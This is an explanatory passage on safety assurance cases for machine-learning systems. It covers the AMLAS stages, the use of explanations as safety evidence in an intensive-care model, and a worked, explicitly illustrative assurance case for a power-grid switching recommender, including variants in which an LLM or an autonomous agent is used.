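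A weak assurance case written in GSN can look as orderly as a strong one, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that using the notation does not make an argument true.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

York's method for machine learning, AMLAS, links each stage of a model's development to a piece of the argument. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe six stages. The grid examples here are illustrations:

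1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the model has to meet. A separate safeguard can reduce the burden on the model, and engineers have to allow for automation bias if the safeguard is a person. For the grid recommender, the requirement might be that its advice rarely overloads another line.
2. **Requirements.** They turn this into properties they can measure, including accuracy and robustness to unusual inputs. The model might have to predict every line's load to within three percentage points, even with one measurement missing.
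3. **Data.** They define what data would be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and then collect it. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly from men (93.6%). A grid model might have the same problem with summer and winter.
4. **Learning.** Developers train the model, test it on separate data, and record why they chose this type of model and these settings.
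5. **Verification.** People who are sufficiently independent of the developers test every requirement on data that the developers have not seen. They may also use mathematical proof, but the result has to mean something in practice. A proof that the advice stays the same if a load reading changes by 1% doesn't cover a wrong switch position.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model, predict what errors it will make, and design the rest of the system to tolerate them. They also monitor whether the assumptions behind the tests still hold. The stage applies again to every update.

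The engineers may have to return to an earlier stage because of what they find at a later one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency braking, reports that the full process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

AMLAS covers only the model. It assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct, so a company could complete all six stages for a recommender that meets the wrong requirement. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before use, so it suits a trained grid recommender better than an LLM.

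Habli and colleagues extend the method to general-purpose models, which developers train without a specific system in mind. Their BIG argument keeps AMLAS for single-purpose models and adds a separate argument about a general-purpose model's capabilities and guardrails, with evidence from evaluations, independent audits and attempts to make the model misbehave. Both are part of a wider argument about the system and its ethics. A grid company could get some of this evidence from the LLM's supplier, but testing whether a model refuses to help build weapons doesn't show whether it picks the right coupler.

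More specialised work has followed. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) proposes reusable arguments for driving models that combine vision, language and action. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) offers a formal language for stating what each kind of test of an agent is meant to establish, and explains what the tests establish together. It also cites older work on why diverse evidence need not be independent, a point that matters a great deal for the grid case.

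### Which safety claims explanations can support

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) presents part of a safety case that uses explanations as evidence. The case concerns a model that uses intensive-care records to predict whether a patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Patients whose breathing tube is removed too early may need it urgently reinserted, and removing it too late prolongs their risk of pneumonia.

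They chose an opaque neural network because it scored 0.923 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best interpretable model, logistic regression, scored 0.827. They then used three kinds of explanation:

| Claim | Explanation used as evidence | Result | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training data suit the purpose | The training examples that most influenced one prediction | Of the 15 most harmful examples, three were patients whose tube had to go back in | Whether such patients also harm other predictions |
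| The model relies on medically sensible factors | Attributions averaged over all patients | Sedation, oxygen level and ventilator mode ranked highest; ethnicity, gender and age had little influence | Whether the attributions are faithful, and whether they hold for small groups of patients |
| Small changes in the inputs do not reverse the prediction | Counterfactuals for one patient | At least five of the 25 inputs had to change | Other patients, and smaller changes that the software did not find |

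The evidence for leaving the failed removals out of the training data is weaker than it looks. Jia and colleagues trained one network with the failed removals and one without, and examined a patient for whom the two disagreed and the network trained without them was right. That network may have been wrong for other patients. To justify leaving the failed removals out, they would need to count the patients for whom it was right and those for whom it was wrong.

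Clinicians and the medical literature supported the ranking of factors, but expert approval can't show that an attribution is faithful to the model. The safety case includes a claim that the attribution method was a reasonable choice, though a stronger case would add the planted-cause test described earlier.

Jia and colleagues see no role for explanations in showing that the software is built correctly and gives repeatable results. They measure accuracy in the usual way. They conclude that explanations are useful but cannot assure safety by themselves, and that clinical trials will often be necessary too.

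On the grid, influential examples could lead engineers to old cases with wrong switch positions, and counterfactuals could show where a tiny change in a reading reverses the advice. These methods would help engineers improve the model before it enters service, but they would not show that operators can cope when the tool fails.

### The grid recommender's case

The recommender in this case is a trained model that proposes switching actions for an overloaded line. All numbers below are illustrative. The top claim is that, within the operating envelope, using the recommender carries no greater risk of an unsafe switching action than current practice does.

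Three definitions set the context:

- The envelope is the one given earlier for the coupler recommendation (one tripped line, fresh measurements and a total load within the tested range), and the operator has 15 minutes.
- A switching action is unsafe if it pushes another line over its limit or raises the load on the overloaded one.
- Current practice means that operators use their existing tools, and that they take an unsafe switching action in 1% of overloads.

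The risk has to be measured per overload, not per switching action. Suppose operators now take a switching action in 20 of every 100 overloads, and 5% of those actions are unsafe. With the recommender, they might act in 80, with 2% of those actions unsafe. Each action is less likely to be unsafe, but the number of unsafe actions per 100 overloads rises from 1 to 1.6.

The case divides the top claim into six smaller ones:

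| Claim | Acceptance criterion (illustrative) | Evidence (illustrative) | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy:** the advice is rarely unsafe | Unsafe in no more than 2% of recommendations | At most 12 unsafe recommendations in 1,000 independent test cases | A test set that the developers had seen, or that predates a new line |
| **Recognition:** the tool withholds advice in unfamiliar states | Withholds it in at least 80% of states outside the envelope, and at most 10% inside | Correct in 88 of 100 unusual states, devised by engineers who did not build the detector | A plausible combination of conditions that the detector accepts and nobody tested |
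| **Check:** a separate power-flow calculation stops unsafe advice | Stops at least 90% of it, within 20 seconds | Stops 280 of 300 actions known to be unsafe | A grid model or switch positions shared with the recommender |
| **Refusal:** operators reject unsafe advice that passes the check | Reject at least 40% of it | Reject 27 of 50 planted errors in a simulator, under the real time limit | Planted errors that the check would have stopped anyway |
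| **Loss:** operators can work safely when the tool fails or withholds advice | Unsafe switching in no more than 3% of such overloads | At most three unsafe actions in 260 simulated failures, at different moments in the 15 minutes | Results that worsen after two years of relying on the tool |
| **Updates:** only tested versions give live advice | No exceptions | Matching hashes for every recommendation, and an audit of changes | A new grid model installed without repeating the tests |

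Operators only see unsafe advice that has passed the check, and this advice will usually be harder to recognise than unsafe advice in general. If the errors planted to test the refusal claim are blatant, the trial will overestimate the protection that operators provide.

The criteria can be combined by considering 10,000 overloads inside the envelope. The tool withholds advice in 1,000 of them and makes recommendations in the other 9,000. Of these recommendations, 180 are unsafe. The check stops 162 of the unsafe recommendations, and operators refuse seven of the remaining 18 and follow 11.

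Operators also act alone in about 1,610 overloads: the 1,000 without advice, the 162 with blocked advice, and about 448 in which they reject the advice, assuming they also reject 5% of safe recommendations. If 3% of these overloads end in an unsafe action, that adds about 48 unsafe actions, bringing the total to 59, compared with 100 under current practice.

Testing the top claim directly would be much harder. If the true figures were 59 and 100, a trial would need about 5,800 simulated overloads with the recommender and 5,800 without it to have a good chance of showing the difference. At 15 minutes each, these would take 2,900 hours in the simulator. Dividing the claim lets engineers use computers to test the accuracy of the model and the check, and reserve the operators' time for the refusal and loss claims.

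The division relies on a multiplication that assumes the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a switch position is out of date in 1% of overloads, and in half of those it leads the recommender to suggest an unsafe action that operators alone would not have taken. If the check and the operator's screen use the same position, neither the check nor the operator will catch the error. That adds 50 unsafe actions, bringing the total to about 109, which makes the top claim false. Every component may still have passed its own test if the tests used correct positions.

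The company can reduce this risk by having the check compare recorded switch positions with measured currents. If a coupler is recorded as open but carries current, the check should block the advice. The company also needs to find out how often its recorded positions are wrong by comparing them with what crews find in the substations.

The top claim can fail even if nothing is wrong with the recommender, because the baseline may be wrong. If a careful study found that current practice is unsafe in only 0.5% of overloads, the limit would be 50 in 10,000, and 59 would be too many. The baseline therefore needs evidence too, and real incidents are too rare to provide it. Even at a rate of 1%, a grid with 20 serious overloads a year would have one unsafe action every five years.

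The table has no row for explanations. The assurance case credits an explanation on the operator's screen only if it raises the share of unsafe advice that operators reject in the simulator. The case also doesn't count overloads that nobody relieves. A recommender that withheld all advice would never cause an unsafe action, so the company also needs a claim that overloads last no longer than they do now.

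### Changing one fact at a time

| Claim | The model becomes an LLM | 30 seconds instead of 15 minutes | Falsified measurements | The tool may act by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | New tests | Fails | Fails | Needs tests in normal operation too |
| Recognition | New detector | Needs a faster test | Fails | Needs tests in normal operation too |
| Check | Holds if it tests the exact action | Leaves too little time | Fails if it shares the data | Becomes the main safeguard |
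| Refusal | New trials | Fails | Much weaker | Disappears |
| Loss | New trials | Fails | New trials | New trials |
| Updates | Harder to control | Holds | Holds, if attackers cannot change the software | Has to cover permissions as well |

If an LLM replaces the trained model, the check can still work, because a load calculation doesn't depend on where the proposal came from. But the LLM has to choose from a list of real switching actions, and the screen has to display the exact action that passed the check. Otherwise the operator might read "close coupler 4" in the LLM's text when the action that passed was "open coupler 4".

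The company would have to repeat the accuracy tests, running each incident several times with different wordings and with misleading notes from an earlier shift. It would also have to repeat the refusal trials, because the LLM's fluent reasons may persuade operators to accept unsafe advice. If 6% of the LLM's advice were unsafe and operators rejected only 20% of the unsafe advice that passed the check, the total would rise from 59 to about 101. The company would also need the general-purpose part of the BIG argument and a contract that bars the supplier from changing the model without notice.

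**A limit of 30 seconds.** If the line had to be relieved within 30 seconds, the recommender would be useless because it takes two minutes to compute its answer. Even an instant answer would come too late, because the operator would have only ten seconds left after the check and redispatch takes eight minutes. No control room relies on a person to relieve a line in 30 seconds, so the current practice to compare against would be automatic protection.

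The recommender could instead help engineers prepare actions in advance. In the morning, it could propose one action for each line that might trip. The engineers would check every proposal and load the approved ones into conventional equipment that acts automatically. Any refusal by the operator would then come hours before the incident. The assurance case would need new evidence that the equipment is dependable enough to act automatically, and that an action approved at 9:00 is still safe when a line trips at 15:00.

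Falsified measurements undermine more of the assurance case than any other change. The 2% figure for unsafe advice is an average over ordinary overloads, but an attacker doesn't choose situations at random. The attacker needs only one set of false readings that produces unsafe advice and passes the check, and can then reuse it. A faithful explanation won't help, because it will give the false reading as the reason for the advice.

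The company could exclude attacks from the envelope, but an operator who sees a convincing false reading can't tell that the envelope no longer applies. A better option would be to add a claim, such as that an attacker who controls every measurement from one substation cannot get unsafe advice past the check. Security specialists who know how the tool works would provide the evidence by attempting such an attack. The check would need readings from the far ends of the substation's lines, sent over a separate network, because the current entering a line should nearly match the current leaving it.

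If the tool is allowed to act by itself, all 18 unsafe actions that pass the check take place, but operators no longer refuse safe advice, and they act alone less often. The total falls from 59 to about 53, so removing the operator appears to make the grid slightly safer.

That conclusion is unsafe because the calculation counts only overloads. A recommender that malfunctions on a quiet night gives bad advice that an operator can ignore, but an agent can open a coupler when nothing was wrong and take five actions before anyone looks at the screen. The claim would therefore have to set a limit on unsafe actions per year, including those during normal operation, and the company would have to run the tool for a long time without giving it control of the switches. It would also need conventional limits on how many actions the agent can take, a way to reverse them, and evidence that operators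 can take over partway through a sequence. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* derives a guarantee for a gate, but the guarantee covers only a stated property under stated conditions, so other kinds of harm can still get through.

### Criticisms of assurance cases

A team whose job is to argue that the recommender is acceptable will naturally look for tests it passes, which is a form of confirmation bias. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommends evaluating an argument critically throughout its development, preferably by stating challenges and answering them. This should help, but a team can also invent weak challenges that are easy to answer. A grid company could instead ask engineers from another control room to raise the challenges, and reward them for every claim they defeat.

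An assurance case can also become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues say the review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan highlighted this risk. They argue that a safety case should be a way of thinking about safety, not merely a document. That is a fair description of a good case, but regulators also need a way to recognise a bad one. One useful sign is whether the case has ever changed a decision, for example by delaying an update until operators had repeated their trials.

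Length makes the problem worse. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that assurance cases tend to run to several hundred pages and that people still review them mostly by hand. It proposes using LLMs to help, with a person kept in the loop. An LLM could be good at finding claims with no evidence attached, but it would be a poor judge of a case about a recommender that runs on the same LLM, since it might share the errors it is supposed to find.

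The third danger is false precision, as in the grid case. The total of 59 is less exact than it looks, because switch positions that are wrong in 1% of overloads are enough to push it over the limit. It also wrongly implies that the tool would be safer without the operator. The numbers are still useful for finding which assumptions matter. Undetected errors that affect all the safeguards at once can add at most 41 unsafe actions in 10,000 overloads, or about 0.4%, before the top claim fails. A reviewer can challenge that percentage more easily than a phrase like "adequately independent".

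There is little evidence on whether assurance cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics have pointed to a lack of robust evidence for safety cases as a regulatory approach, and that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, not because anyone has proved their value. This admission is somewhat more credible because several of these researchers developed AMLAS.

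A company can at least test its own review process. It could plant ten flaws in a copy of the grid case, such as a test set that predates a new line or a check that reads the recommender's switch positions, and count how many the reviewers find. If they find only three, their approval of the real case is weak evidence that it is sound.
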